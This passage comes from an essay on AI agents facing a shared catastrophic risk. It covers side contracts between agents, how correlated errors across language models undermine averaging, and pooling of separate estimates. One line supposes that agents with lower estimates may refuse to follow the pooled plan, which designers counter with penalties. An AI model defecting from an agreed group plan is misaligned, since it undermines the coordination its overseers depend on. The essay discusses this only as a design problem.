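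The contract needs the other pair because a payment that depended on the agents' own disaster would never fall due if they reached the target, and the promise to pay would likely be worthless if they missed it. Suppose the unworried agent offers, for a fee now, to pay 30 units if disaster strikes the two of them. The promise costs it 6 units by its own estimate, and the worried agent would value a reliable promise at 21. But the disaster that triggers the payment also destroys the savings it would come from. An agent that can't be made to pay will sign regardless of what it believes, so its signature doesn't reveal its estimate. Holding the money somewhere the disaster can't reach would solve this for a local catastrophe, but not for one that reaches everything.

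Even a contract that both sides honour can be a mistake. The promises in the example only move money between the two agents, so the agents can't both profit from them on average. They sign partly because at least one of them wrongly expects to profit. If the true risk is 0.45, they spend 40 units to prevent an expected loss of 36.

### The value of separate errors

Disagreement is also useful for estimating the risk. When agents average their estimates, independent errors tend to cancel, but an error they all share remains in the average and affects every agent at once.

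Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, use an exact identity to make the point:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the members − spread of the members around their average

where the spread is the average squared distance. If the true risk is 0.6 and two agents say 0.4 and 0.8, each has a squared error of 0.04, the spread is also 0.04, and their average is exactly right. If both say 0.4, there is no spread and the whole error remains.

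Averaging helps less when the agents' errors are more correlated. If the correlation is ρ, six equally accurate estimates are worth as much as 6 ÷ (1 + 5ρ) independent ones. The table applies this to a true risk of 0.6, assuming each agent's error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2. An average below 0.5 would lead risk-neutral agents to let the group fail.

| Correlation between errors | Independent estimates that six are worth | Chance that the average is below 0.5 |
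|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 3 | 19% |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 29% |
| 1 | 1 | 31% |

The third row uses a figure from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026). Spiro asked three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast 568 questions that had already been settled. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. All three also tended to overestimate the chance of a "yes" answer. The 0.77 figure probably exaggerates the problem, because Spiro measured errors against what happened. Two perfect forecasters who both say 0.6 are both off by 0.4 when the event occurs, so their errors match although neither has made a mistake. The models are also old, from the generation of GPT-4o.

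Tests with definite right answers avoid the first difficulty and support the same conclusion. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different developers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions.

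These results weaken the current case for diversity, since a group of different models may already be close to a group of copies. But they also make any remaining independence more valuable. Aitchison and colleagues tested every combination of five forecasts from five models, with at most three from any one model, on 113 questions about world events. The best combination used four of the models. Grok 4 was the hardest of these to replace. It ranked only third in accuracy on its own but made less typical predictions. The differences were small, and the test covered a single tournament.

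Training every agent to give the same estimate would remove the spread in estimates, but it would also expose many groups to the same mistake. If a thousand groups all rely on one estimate and it is too low, they will all miss their targets, whereas if each group's estimate had its own independent error, only some would underestimate the danger.

### Estimating separately, acting on one figure

A supporter of shared estimates can reply that agents could each form an estimate before seeing the others', then all act on a pooled figure. This would give the group the accuracy of separate estimates while still letting its members coordinate.

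There is reasonable evidence that pooling estimates can work for language models. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) cites a finding that the median forecast of twelve models was about as accurate as a human crowd's. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, collected separate estimates from 15 models on prediction-market questions. Two methods for combining the estimates, trained on 160 earlier questions, did better on 94 later ones than any individual model or simple average. One of them was just a weighted combination, so most of the benefit seems to come from learning how much to rely on each model. The human traders were still considerably more accurate.

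Pooling seems the best way to reach a shared estimate, if the agents are honest and act on the pooled figure. Agents whose own estimates are lower may be tempted to refuse, so the group needs one of the contracts or penalties above to hold them to the plan. Designers should also record the separate estimates, because a pooled 0.6 needs different checks when six agents all estimated 0.6 than when their estimates ranged from 0.2 to 0.9.

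Pooling the agents' estimates can't remove an error they all share. Learning which agents to trust takes many questions with known answers, and a catastrophe that has never happened provides none. Designers would have to weight the agents by their accuracy on other kinds of questions, without knowing whether agents that forecast elections well also forecast disasters well.
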